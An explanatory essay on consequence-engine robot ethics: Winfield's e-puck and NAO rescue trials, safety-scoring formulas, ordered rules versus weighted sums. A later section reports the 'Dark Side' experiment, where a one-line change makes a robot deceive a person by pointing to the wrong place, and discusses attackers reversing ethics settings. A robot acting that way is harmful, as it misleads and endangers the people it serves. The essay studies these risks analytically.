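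Winfield argues that an engine that only blocks actions can't make a robot less safe, because wrongly blocking a safe action only makes the robot too cautious, and wrongly allowing an unsafe one only lets it do what it would have done without the engine. This is true of each mistake alone, but the two together can make the robot less safe. In the example, a controller on its own might go right, which is safe. An engine that wrongly blocked going right and wrongly allowed going left would send the robot into the wall.

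### A person walking towards a hole

Suppose a person is also walking towards the hole and the robot is close enough to get in her way. The ratings run from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, and a low-speed collision scores 4. The last column, the sum of the two ratings, is not in the original table.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
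| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it returns the action or actions least dangerous for the person. Here the person's danger ratings differ, and going ahead right has the lowest, 4, so the robot does that and deliberately bumps into her before she reaches the hole. A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still.

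Adding up the danger leads to the same choice, since 8 is the lowest total. But if the designer rated the collision 6 for both the person and the robot, perhaps because the robot is heavier, the total for intercepting her would rise to 12. A robot that adds up danger would then stand still or go left, at 10 each, and let her fall. A robot that follows the rule would still intercept her, because the danger to her would be 6 instead of 10. In general, if the collision has the same rating for both, a robot that adds up danger prefers intercepting only when that rating is below 5, while one that follows the rule prefers it at any rating below 10.

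The rule therefore depends much less on exact numbers, which are hard to justify, but it ignores how much danger the robot faces. It would allow a danger rating of 10 for the robot if that lowered the person's rating from 10 to 9. That may be what a designer wants for a cheap robot.

The rule, read literally, also has a gap. Suppose the person stands still on the right, well away from the hole. Going right would hit her, and the other three actions would leave her rating at 0. Since her ratings differ, the second part of the rule applies and returns all three, including driving straight into the hole. A ranking with strict priority would use the robot's own danger to choose among actions that are equally good for the person. The later verified version of the engine compares outcomes in an explicit order.

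Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches Asimov's first law, but they don't claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whose comments appear in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), thought it could legitimately count as ethical in a limited sense. She argued that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the robot takes into account one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't choose the right action all things considered.

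### How many actions fit into half a second

The engine has to finish before the scene changes too much, which limits how many actions it can try:

number of actions = simulator speed × length of cycle ÷ look-ahead

Winfield and colleagues used Stage, an open-source robot simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine repeated its cycle every 0.5 seconds, so it could simulate 600 × 0.5 = 300 seconds of movement per cycle. With a look-ahead of 10 seconds for each action, it could simulate 30 actions per cycle.

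A longer or more detailed forecast reduces the number of actions the robot can simulate in each cycle. Looking 20 seconds ahead instead of 10 would leave 15 actions, as would a more detailed simulator that ran at half the speed. A one-second cycle would allow 60 actions, but the robot would react half as often. Ten seconds was enough here because the robots cover at most a metre in that time, whereas a person walking at a normal pace covers more than ten metres.

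A detailed simulation of a complicated robot can be too slow. Winfield cites a model of a humanoid robot with a human-like skeleton that ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that speed, a ten-second forecast of a single action would take about 40 seconds. He suggests a simulator that adds detail only when it detects a hazard, and an engine that starts only when something nearby begins to move.

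The figure of 30 also depends on the robot keeping to one action for the whole ten seconds. If it could switch to any of the 30 halfway through, there would be 900 sequences to try. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) lists this growth as an unsolved problem. The engine it describes avoids the problem by simulating each action as if the robot would never switch, although the real robot can switch every half second.

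### The e-puck trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side. Other e-pucks acted as proxy humans, which drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

In the trials, each candidate action was a move to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal, rather than one of the four rated actions in the table. These 30 moves used the whole budget. The team scored the points with potential functions, which work like slopes that the robot follows. One function drew the robot towards its goal. A stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger, and was zero when there was no danger. The engine added the functions together and then factored in the danger it predicted for every robot. Later work on humanoid robots used a smooth, S-shaped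 score of distance from danger. The e-puck trials are therefore better evidence for the prediction loop than for the exact rule.

In the first trial the robot was alone. Its goal lay beyond the hole, so steering only towards the goal would have taken it straight in. The engine penalised moves that ended in the hole, and the robot drove around it every time.

The second trial added one proxy human, a second robot heading for the hole, and the first robot saved it in every run. In a typical run, both were moving by 2.4 seconds. At 4.0 seconds the engine had predicted the fall and the first robot had turned to intercept, and by 5.6 seconds it was in the proxy human's path. The proxy human swerved to avoid a collision and so missed the hole, and the first robot went on to its goal. It never had to push the proxy human because it could rely on it to swerve.

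In the third trial, two proxy humans started at equal distances from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the robot saved one of them in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

### Why the robot dithered

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time to save one of the two proxy humans. Videos showed it starting towards one, turning towards the other almost at once, and reaching neither. The forecasts were correct, since both proxy humans were heading for the hole. But the engine gave the two rescues almost equal scores, and because it recalculated the scores from scratch every half second, a small change in position could change which rescue scored higher.

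Noise helped by breaking the tie in some runs. Real robots never start in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one proxy human first. The robot then set off to save that one, and the rest of the run resembled the second trial. If the robot completed the first rescue quickly enough, it had time for another.

Humanoid NAO robots showed the same behaviour as the e-pucks. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes five trials of the same dilemma with a NAO robot he calls "pathologically indecisive". In three of them it set off towards one proxy human and then turned to the other.

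The team could have added a rule for choosing between the two but decided that this was a matter for ethicists. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one victim, but a weaker reason not to make the robot stick to its choice. A robot that tossed a coin and kept to the result would give both the same chance and should save one in nearly every run. However, it might keep heading for someone who has already stopped. It would need to drop its choice when that person is no longer in danger, but not merely because the other rescue now scores slightly better.

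### The help the robot had

A motion-capture system tracked all the robots from outside the arena, and the team gave the e-puck the position of the hole. The e-puck used its own infrared sensors only to avoid obstacles at short range. The simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. The simulated world was programmed in advance, so the robot could not have responded if someone had moved the hole.

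The robot also didn't have to work out how the proxy humans behave. The engine assumed that each would continue in a straight line at its current speed, which was nearly true because the team had programmed them that way. When they drifted off course, the next cycle corrected the forecast. *Artificial consciousness*, an assessment from outside the group, treats the need to build such models as the weakness of the approach. The trials show that a simple robot can act on simulated consequences in real time if someone has already solved the problem of perception for it.

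### How far ahead to look

Past a certain point, looking further ahead makes the robot's choices worse, even if it has the computing power to do so. Blum and colleagues recorded six e-pucks for 489 seconds and compared their real paths with simulated ones. The typical error, as a share of the distance travelled, grew steadily with the look-ahead. Most of it probably came from the tracking system, whose coordinates were about 3° out of line with the arena, enough to misplace a wall one metre away by about 5 cm. Repeating the forecast every half second limits the effect of these errors, because a collision becomes easier to predict as it gets closer.

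Even a perfect simulator should not look too far ahead. Almost any action leads to a dangerous encounter eventually, so a robot that gave distant dangers full weight would have no acceptable action left. A designer could give later dangers less weight, but Blum and colleagues varied the look-ahead for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If the engine predicted no danger, it looked 50% further in the next cycle, and if it predicted danger, it shortened the look-ahead by 20% and simulated the action again at once. The engine also ignored other robots and destinations outside an area around the robot. These measures reduced the work to about nine simulations per cycle.

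They tested this engine in a narrow corridor, where one e-puck had to get past five others that were moving. They counted it as dangerous whenever another robot came within 22 cm. For comparison, they ran a robot that drove straight for the far end and used only its infrared sensors to avoid collisions.

| Average over 54 runs with real robots | Sensors only | With consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
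| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

When Blum and colleagues ran the whole experiment in simulation, the engine reduced the time in danger to 0.3%. The forecasts were better because the same simulator produced both the forecast and the "real" movement. The difference between 0.3% and 2.0% gives a rough idea of how much imperfect prediction adds to the time in danger, even with excellent tracking and robots whose program is known.

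Prediction becomes harder when the other agents are also predicting. In another of Winfield's experiments, two robots with consequence engines drove towards each other, each assuming that the other would go straight on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, both turned to the same side at the same moment and had to sidestep again.

### Replacing the proxy humans with people

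People are less predictable than e-pucks. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a robot that plans around forecasts of people's movements. Eighty participants, working in pairs, walked between tables in a space 3.5 metres square, building towers of blocks, while a robot drove between the same tables. Half the pairs were in Michigan, with a slim 24.5 kg robot, and half were in Toulouse, with a 227 kg one. The robot's planner stayed the same, but it used five different methods of predicting each pair's movements, one of which was to ignore them.

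The table gives the average distance between where a person was and where the robot had predicted, over a look-ahead of 4.8 seconds.

| How the robot predicted people | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| They stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| They keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network trained on pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Planner that assumes people cooperate | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

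The straight-line assumption, which the e-puck also used, had the lowest error at both sites. It also needed little computing, so the robot could update its plan 50 times a second, compared with 20 for the neural network and 8 for the cooperative planner. But an error of about a metre is larger than the hole in the e-puck experiment. A robot whose consequence engine relied on forecasts this poor would often intercept people who were in no danger and fail to intercept others who were.

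A lower average error did not make the robot more useful either. People and robot together got more done when the robot ignored people than when it used the neural network or the cooperative planner, although the neural network caused participants less discomfort than ignoring them did. Stratton and colleagues point out that forecasts with the same average error can have very different effects. For example, if the robot underestimates a person's speed, it may try to pass in front of them and block their way. For a robot that scores harm, the errors that matter are those that change which action scores best, and an average over all positions doesn't measure them.

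The study also casts doubt on the e-puck's method of rescuing others, which worked because the proxy human always swerved. Stratton and colleagues found that people did much less than the robot to avoid a collision. In Michigan, people moved slightly towards a collision on average, perhaps because the small robot was easy to ignore. These people were busy with a task and the robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so they may have felt safe. Still, a robot that steps in front of a distracted person can't count on her to turn away, so the collision in the table may actually happen.

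One remedy is to predict a person's response to each action the robot could take, instead of predicting the person's path once and planning around it. *CARE* (2026) applies this idea to robots that carry things under a person's guidance. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses the robot's own movement to predict when someone walking towards it will stop and step aside. Another remedy is to ask the person, as in some of Winfield's experiments, where the robot called out "danger!" If the proxy human answered that it had understood, the robot reclassified the proxy as responsible and did not intervene.

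### Learning the simulator

Designers can't program every kitchen or workshop in advance, so many robotics groups now train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after an action. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a consequence engine for a robot arm. The arm's control program proposes about a second of movements. A video model then generates a rough picture of the result, and a small network called Safe-Guard scores the risk from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm retreats a little and the program proposes different movements.

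The check takes 32 milliseconds and predicts one second of movement, so it runs about 30 times faster than real time. That is a twentieth of the speed of the e-puck's simulator, and the look-ahead is a tenth as long, but the model works from camera images and needs no outside tracking or hand-built world. One second of warning may be enough to stop an arm from knocking over a cup, but it leaves little time to reach someone who is walking into danger.

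To train Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some would go wrong, ran them in simulators and on a real arm, and labelled about 25,000 short segments by what physically happened. They then staged hazards for the real arm in 60 runs. The check reduced the number of runs that ended in a hazard from 43 to 6. A version without the predicted images still reduced it to 13, so most of the gain came from judging the planned movement against the current scene. In separate tests, the predicted images helped most with slips and falls, which often can't be inferred from the arm's commands.

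In simulation, the system reduced the share of runs with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% on tasks it had trained on, but only from 29.8% to 17.3% on new tasks. A learned model can also fail in ways that are hard to spot. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. The model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a short delay then leaves the robot no time to stop.

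Safe-Guard's ranking is much cruder than its prediction. Its training data gives a dropped object and a knife touching someone's hand the same "hazard" label, and its score reflects how likely a hazard is, not how bad it would be or who would suffer. It is therefore closer to Winfield's first engine, which only separated safe actions from unsafe ones, than to the table with the hole.

General-purpose AI models can at least answer questions about severity. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 319 scenarios based on hospital injury reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They did worse on the questions a consequence engine has to answer. The best scores were 74% for how an action would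 change the risk and 66% for how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. Newer models still have trouble with physical detail. On Shan and colleagues' benchmark of 300 robot movements, the best of ten recent general models scored 73.0% without examples, while the much smaller Safe-Guard scored 94.2%.

Timing is another difficulty. Jindal and colleagues also showed the models short videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds on average. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tests models on when a robot should speak up or step in, and the newer GPT-6 Astra mistimed its warnings by 4.08 seconds on average. The e-puck was in the proxy human's path about 1.6 seconds after it turned to intercept, so a four-second error could easily have made it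 too late for the rescue.

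## Turning simulated outcomes into one number

The e-puck trials tested the consequence engine's predictions more than its scores. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) applied the idea to humanoid NAO robots and added a scoring formula short enough to work out by hand. For each possible action, their ethical layer predicts where the robot and a person will end up and turns the result into one number. The layer can also override the robot's ordinary controller.

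Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 journal article, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, describes the same four experiments as their earlier preprint but uses a different rule for combining the scores.

In people, ethical decisions probably rely on the same processes as any other decision. Vanderelst and Winfield nevertheless thought engineers should keep the ethical part of a robot separate, so that they can test it without testing the whole robot and swap in different rules for a different user or workplace.

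### What the layer does each second

The experiments took place in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres containing two small tables, A and B, either of which the team could declare dangerous. A second NAO played the person. It walked at up to 3 cm a second and the ethical robot at up to 8 cm a second, so the ethical robot had time to get in its way. As in the e-puck trials, the robot had outside help, here from four overhead cameras that tracked both NAOs.

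About once a second, the system goes through four steps:

1. **Infer the person's goal.** Each NAO turns its head towards the place it is walking to. The system compares the direction of the person's gaze with the directions of A and B, and picks the table with the smaller angle.
2. **List the alternatives.** There are up to five places the robot could go: A, B and three evenly spaced points on the straight line between the person and her goal. If she is standing still, only the two tables remain. The journal version also drops any point that she would reach before the robot.
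3. **Extrapolate the paths.** Both walk in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If they come within half a metre of each other, the simulation stops them there. Otherwise each reaches its destination.
4. **Score the result.** The score depends on how far from the danger each of them ends up.

Five alternatives are few compared with the e-puck's 30, but three of them lie on the person's path, where a rescue could happen. Vanderelst and Winfield also cite research suggesting that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time. But the robot can't shout a warning, because its short list doesn't include shouting. For more capable robots, the preprint proposes searching for further alternatives when the existing ones score badly. For example, a robot that foresees hitting someone with a door could add the option of warning them first.

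The journal version states four assumptions about the person:

- She walks straight to her goal.
- Her safety depends on her distance from the dangerous place.
- She stops when the robot is less than half a metre away.
- She prefers the robot to follow her orders.

The rescue depends on the third assumption, which was true here because the NAO playing the person was programmed to stop. A real person might walk round the robot. The second assumption leaves out how bad the danger is, so a person who reaches a wet floor gets the same score as one who reaches an open lift shaft.

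### A score for distance from danger

The formula for safety is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the final distance from the danger in metres, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The same formula gives one score for the person and another for the robot. It produces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The 0.25 is the distance at which the score is exactly one half, and the 10 sets how steeply the curve rises there.

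| Final distance from danger | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.1 m | 0.18 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 0.6 m | 0.97 |

At the danger itself, for example, the exponent is −10 × (0 − 0.25) = 2.5. Since e to the power 2.5 is about 12.2, the score is 1/13.2, or about 0.08.

The layer treats the person as safe if her score is above 0.75. The score q equals 0.75 when the exponential equals 1/3, so d = 0.25 + (ln 3)/10, or about 0.36 metres.

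The S-shaped curve suits a rescue robot better than plain distance would. Beyond half a metre it is almost flat, so keeping someone two metres from a hole instead of one barely raises the score. Near a quarter of a metre, a change of 8 cm moves the score by 0.2.

Vanderelst and Winfield chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. That is plausible for these trials, in which the simulated person either reaches the table or stops well short of it, but it would not hold if the person stopped near the line between danger and safety. With a steepness of 5 instead of 10, that line would move from 0.36 to 0.47 metres, and a person who stopped at 0.4 metres would no longer count as safe.

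None of the NAOs in the arena could reach the danger, because their collision detection also stopped them half a metre from the tables. At that distance the formula gives 0.92, which counts as safe. The simulation leaves out this stop, so a simulated person whom nobody intercepts reaches the table.

### A rescue in numbers

The layer then turns the two scores for each alternative into one. Under the preprint's rule, it adds the robot's score to the person's only if the person is safe and has given no order. Otherwise, it uses the person's score alone.

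Suppose the person is walking towards danger at A while the robot heads for B, which is well away from the danger. The robot could carry on, or it could step between her and the table. If it stepped in, she would stop 0.6 metres from the danger and the robot would stop 0.1 metres from it.

| Robot's action | Person's score | Robot's score | Plain sum | Preprint's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to B | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
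| Intercept | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The rescue scores higher in both right-hand columns, but only barely in the plain sum. If the robot had to stand right at the danger to stop her half a metre away from it, the plain sum for intercepting would be 0.92 + 0.08 = 1.00. A robot that added the scores would carry on to B and let her walk into danger, because its own safety would offset her danger. Under the preprint's rule, the rescue would still score higher, by 1.00 to 0.08.

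The rule gives the person's safety strict priority within a single number. The total is at most 0.75 when she is in danger and always above 0.75 when she is safe, so any action that makes her safe scores higher than any action that does not.

The person's safety stops taking priority over the robot's once she is more than 0.36 metres from danger. In one possible outcome, she stops 0.37 metres from danger and the robot is well clear. In another, she is well clear and the robot is 0.1 metres from danger. The first scores 0.77 + 1.00 = 1.77 and the second 1.00 + 0.18 = 1.18, so the robot would protect itself and leave her one centimetre beyond the threshold. That may be acceptable if the threshold is in the right place, but its position follows from two numbers that nobody had a particular reason to choose.

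The two versions treat orders differently. In the preprint, an order only removes the robot's own danger from the score, so the layer no longer keeps the robot away from places that are dangerous to it. The ordinary controller has to carry out the order, and the layer does not detect whether it does. The journal version scores obedience directly: +1 if an action carries out the order, −1 if it disregards it, and 0 if there is no order. This term and the robot's own safety count only when the person is predicted to be safe. Vanderelst and Winfield explain that disregarding an order lowers the score by more than the robot can gain by staying out of danger. If the person is not predicted to be safe, the total again depends only on her safety score.

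### When the layer steps in

The estimated positions and speeds are noisy, so scores that should be equal will differ slightly. Both versions of the layer therefore override the controller only when the score is higher by a margin of 0.2, but they measure this margin differently.

In the preprint, the gap between the best and the worst alternative must exceed 0.2. In the rescue above, the gap is 1.15 − 0.08 = 1.07, so the layer sends the robot to intercept. In the journal version, the best alternative must beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin is meant to stop the robot from switching back and forth over trivial differences.

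The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two points on the person's path both allow a rescue, one scoring 1.15 and the other 1.10. The preprint's test lets the layer act, since leaving her alone scores 0.08. The journal's test, taken literally, does not, because the two rescue scores differ by only 0.05. But the preprint's test would let the robot switch between the two rescues every second, much as the e-puck switched back and forth between two victims. Comparing the best alternative with what the robot is already doing would avoid both problems. The robot would start a rescue at once and abandon it only for something clearly better.

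### Asimov's laws as a test

To test the layer, the team used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws as the ethical rules. The first forbids a robot to harm humans or let them come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's laws because, unlike utilitarianism, the laws were written specifically for robots dealing with people. Their fixed order also makes them easy to test, since each experiment can set one law against another. Critics had rejected the laws as a guide for real robots, partly because the laws can conflict, and Vanderelst and Winfield did not claim that they would suit any practical use.

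| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Robot starts towards B, which is dangerous; person stands still | Went to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | Same, but the person orders the robot to B | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | Person walks towards A, which is dangerous; robot starts towards B | Intercepted her, then went to B |
| 4. Safety against obedience | Same, but the person orders the robot to B | Intercepted her, then went to B |

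All the experiments used the same code, and the preprint's rule explains each result. In the first, if the person is well clear of the danger, going to B scores 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 and going to A scores 2.00. The gap of 0.92 is large enough for the layer to intervene. In the second, the person's order means only her score counts. That score is the same wherever the robot goes, so the gap is zero and the controller carries out the order. In the fourth, intercepting her scores 0.97 and obeying at once scores 0.08. In a variant of the fourth with the danger at B instead of A, the person was safe and the robot walked into danger as ordered.

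Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five trials of each experiment. That is enough to show that the mechanism works, but not how reliably. A robot that failed one time in five would still pass all five trials about a third of the time. The experiments also don't test the half of the first law that forbids the robot from injuring anyone itself, because no situation gave the robot a reason to.

Even a robot that reliably follows Asimov's laws could behave badly. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* gives the example of an older person who wants to take a steep walk and accepts the risk of a fall. A care robot that puts safety first would have to interfere, although its purpose is to help her live as she chooses. The distance score has the same fault, since it treats a risk someone has accepted the same as one they haven't noticed.

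The layer could run other rules, as long as they judge an action by its outcome and the robot can predict that outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield take a case from the Andersons, who developed JEREMY, in which a patient refuses her medicine. The robot should accept the refusal if both the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are below a set threshold, and otherwise keep reminding her. This rule is easy to write in terms of outcomes, but a simulator that extrapolates walking paths can't predict the effect of a missed dose. A health worker or a database would have to supply the prediction, which amounts to going back to consequences listed in advance.

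### Two people in danger

When the designers added a second person, the layer behaved in a way they had not foreseen. One person walked towards table A and the other towards table B, and both tables were dangerous. The designers had replaced the single person's score with the sum of the two people's scores and left the rest of the software unchanged.

When one person walked faster than the other, the robot went to save the slower one, whereas a sensible rescuer would first have stopped whoever was closest to danger and then gone to the other. In ten further trials, the team set the two speeds equal, and small random differences determined which person the robot tried to save.

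The formula favours the easier rescue. Suppose the robot could stop the fast walker 0.4 metres from danger or the slow one 0.8 metres from it. Leaving the robot's own safety aside, stopping the fast walker scores 0.82 for her and 0.08 for the other, a total of 0.90. Stopping the slow walker scores 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08, so the layer selects that action. Saving the fast walker and then the slow one would score higher than either, but the layer evaluates only single actions, not sequences.

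Adding the two scores also undermines the 0.75 safety threshold, which makes sense only for one person's score. If the layer applies the threshold to the sum, a total of 1.08 counts as safe even though one of the two people has reached the danger.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers need to verify such software formally, and that a separate layer makes this easier. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later built an ethical layer with verifiable reasoning that uses rules instead of the formula. Verification would have caught this problem only if someone had specified the right property to check, such as that the robot never abandons a person it could have saved.

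### One changed line

The formula makes it easy to change which outcomes the robot aims for. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player bets on where it is. They imagined a helpful robot with X-ray vision that points out the right cup.

In the laboratory, two marked places on the floor replaced the cups, and one NAO again played the person. Only the robot had information about which place was right. The layer compared five alternatives: doing nothing, walking to either place, and pointing at either place. It predicted that the person would go wherever the robot pointed. The safety formula was unchanged, except that d was now the final distance from the wrong place.

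The last step turned the person's score and the robot's score into one number. The team wrote this line in three ways:

| Final score | If the person heads for the right place | If she heads for the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful: the person's score | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the right place, and she changes course |
| Competitive: the robot's score | Robot goes there itself and blocks her | Robot goes to the right place and ignores her |
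| Aggressive: minus the person's score | Robot points to the wrong place, and she changes course | Robot does nothing |

Suppose a person is heading for the wrong place. Her score will be 0.08 if the robot leaves her alone and close to 1 if it points to the right place, so the helpful robot points. The aggressive robot uses the same scores with a minus sign in front. Leaving her alone then scores −0.08 and pointing scores close to −1, so it leaves her alone. The team shows three runs of each of the six cases, and the robots behaved as the table describes.

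All three robots made the same forecasts. The aggressive robot misled the person by relying on the same prediction that the helpful robot used to assist her, which was that she would trust its pointing. Half the time, the aggressive robot did harm by standing still, and anyone who saw only those runs could have thought it was switched off.

The competitive robot's behaviour also depended on how the team measured the margin. If it started a metre from the wrong place, standing still scored 0.999, so walking to the right place barely raised the score. It moved because the study used the preprint's test, which compares the best alternative with the worst, and it would have stayed still under the journal's test.

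### Whether tampering is a reason not to build them

Winfield came to a different view of the same experiment. In a 2016 blog post, *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. In an early version of the study, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured building them, as long as there were laws against misuse. By 2018 the two thought the risks "so great as to raise serious doubts" about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield describes changing his mind in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018). In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he kept to the later view and added that no ethical robots were in real-world use.

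Vanderelst and Winfield worried most about hacking. They accept that attackers can also hack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that turning such robots into weapons is much harder. An ethical layer puts control of the robot's behaviour in a few rules, so an attacker who reaches them can redirect all of that behaviour at once. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine someone changing the ethics settings of a whole fleet of cars.

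Others don't think possible misuse is a reason to stop. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a paper on machine ethics in general, Adam Poulsen says people raise this worry about every new technology. Erica Neely points out that someone can drop a heavy object out of a window onto a passer-by, yet nobody tries to make all objects light. British principles for robotics, quoted in Robohub's *The scourge of the robotroll is already upon us* (2013), likewise treat robots as products like any others, which manufacturers should make safe and secure. Winfield replies in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues that ethical robots are a special case, because compromised ethical rules are so dangerous.

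The shell game shows how little an attacker has to change once inside the software, but not whether an ethical layer makes a robot easier to corrupt. The team already had the source code, so they didn't test how hard it is to get in, and they didn't try to corrupt a robot without an ethical layer for comparison. Such a robot may not be much harder to corrupt. If it avoids collisions, it already predicts where people will walk and scores hitting them as bad, and an attacker could reverse the sign of that score too.

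A better argument for caution is Vanderelst and Winfield's point that a robot needs to understand people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions to help them well, and that this understanding gives an attacker more to exploit. Reversing the score of a collision-avoiding robot can make it run into someone, but a care robot with a reversed score might be able to predict which lies the person in its care would believe. On this argument, the danger grows as the robot's predictions improve, and it would remain even if the designers replaced the single number with something harder to reverse.

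Manufacturers can make tampering harder by encrypting the ethical rules and leaving out any settings that a user or technician could change. They can also have the robot check its rules with a secure server before using them, though this fails against someone who steals the keys. If the check fails, the robot shuts down in the 2016 version but continues without explicit ethics in the 2018 version. A care robot in that state could still fetch and carry things, but it would no longer stop anyone from walking into danger.

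Readers of Winfield's blog post suggested spreading the ethics through the robot instead of keeping it in one layer. For example, a separate processor wired directly to the motors could stop any movement that it predicted would hurt someone, even if the main program had selected that movement. Changing one line of code would then not be enough to disable the protection. But engineers would have to verify several components instead of one, and would lose much of the advantage of a separate layer. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a robot that can injure people, because a second check also catches ordinary mistakes, such as a threshold that stops working when another person walks in.

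None of these measures helps if the manufacturer itself adds the minus sign, or makes a subtler change that steers trusting customers towards expensive purchases, because the manufacturer writes the rules and holds the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield know of no technical remedy and rely on ethical standards and the fear of being found out, although they also mention Volkswagen, whose diesel emissions scandal broke in 2015.

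## Ordered rules in place of a single number

Each consequence-engine formula produces a single number, which makes it simple for the robot to choose an action but hard for people to follow the reasons for the choice. Several researchers, including Winfield, later built versions that consider human safety, obedience and the robot's own safety separately, in a fixed order.

### The case against one number

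Dennis and Fisher surveyed working systems and found that every system had to deal with several ethical concerns at once, such as safety, privacy and a person's freedom to decide. Nobody knows how to write a function for human well-being, even though that is arguably always the aim, so designers measure more specific things and have to decide how to balance them.

A weighted sum trades values off against each other at fixed rates. Suppose a care robot scores an action as three times the gain in safety minus the loss of privacy. It will then walk in on someone in the bath whenever the gain in safety is more than a third of the loss of privacy. The person sees the robot come in but doesn't see how it weighed safety against privacy. Dennis and Fisher think people will put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a system that violates their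 privacy and can't explain why.

A designer could publish the weights and have the robot record every term of the sum. But Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that it is often hard to get from a utility function the kind of explanation that people give for their own actions. The person in the bath can understand and object to "safety comes before privacy", but "safety counts three times as much as privacy" means little to someone who doesn't know how the robot measures either.

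A single number also makes model checking harder, because model checking has to go through every possible case. A distance in metres can take infinitely many values, and each one changes the total slightly. If the robot only needs to know which of two actions leaves a person safer, there are three cases: the first action is safer, the second is safer, or there is no difference.

### The case for keeping the formula

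Bremner and colleagues concede that a formula is faster to compute and easier to tune. An engineer who finds the robot slightly too timid can lower one weight by a tenth, whereas with a plain order of priorities, the engineer can only change the order.

A strict order is also an extreme trade-off. If people come before robots, no damage to the robot can justify even slight harm to a person. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) built an ordered version of the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, and they admit that a strict order can be wrong. It may be acceptable for a robot to move too close to someone to avoid being destroyed, but their version can't express this.

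A formula and an ordered set of rules can also rank actions identically. If danger to the person and danger to the robot are both whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplying the person's danger by 11 and adding the robot's gives the same ranking as strict priority for the person, because each point of danger to the person adds 11 and the robot's danger can add at most 10. The 2015 paper notes that suitable weights can reproduce its order, and that the original e-puck program used such weights.

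Some rankings fall between a single order of concerns and a single number. GenEth, the Andersons' program behind the simulated care robot with six actions, gives each action a separate score for every concern and compares two actions by the differences. Under one of its rules, an action that is a little safer might rank higher even if it is much worse for privacy. Other rules can reverse that ranking when the differences are larger or smaller, so a grave loss on one concern can outweigh a slight loss on another. People can still read such rules, but the care robot's rules divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, which leaves more room for mistakes than a single order.

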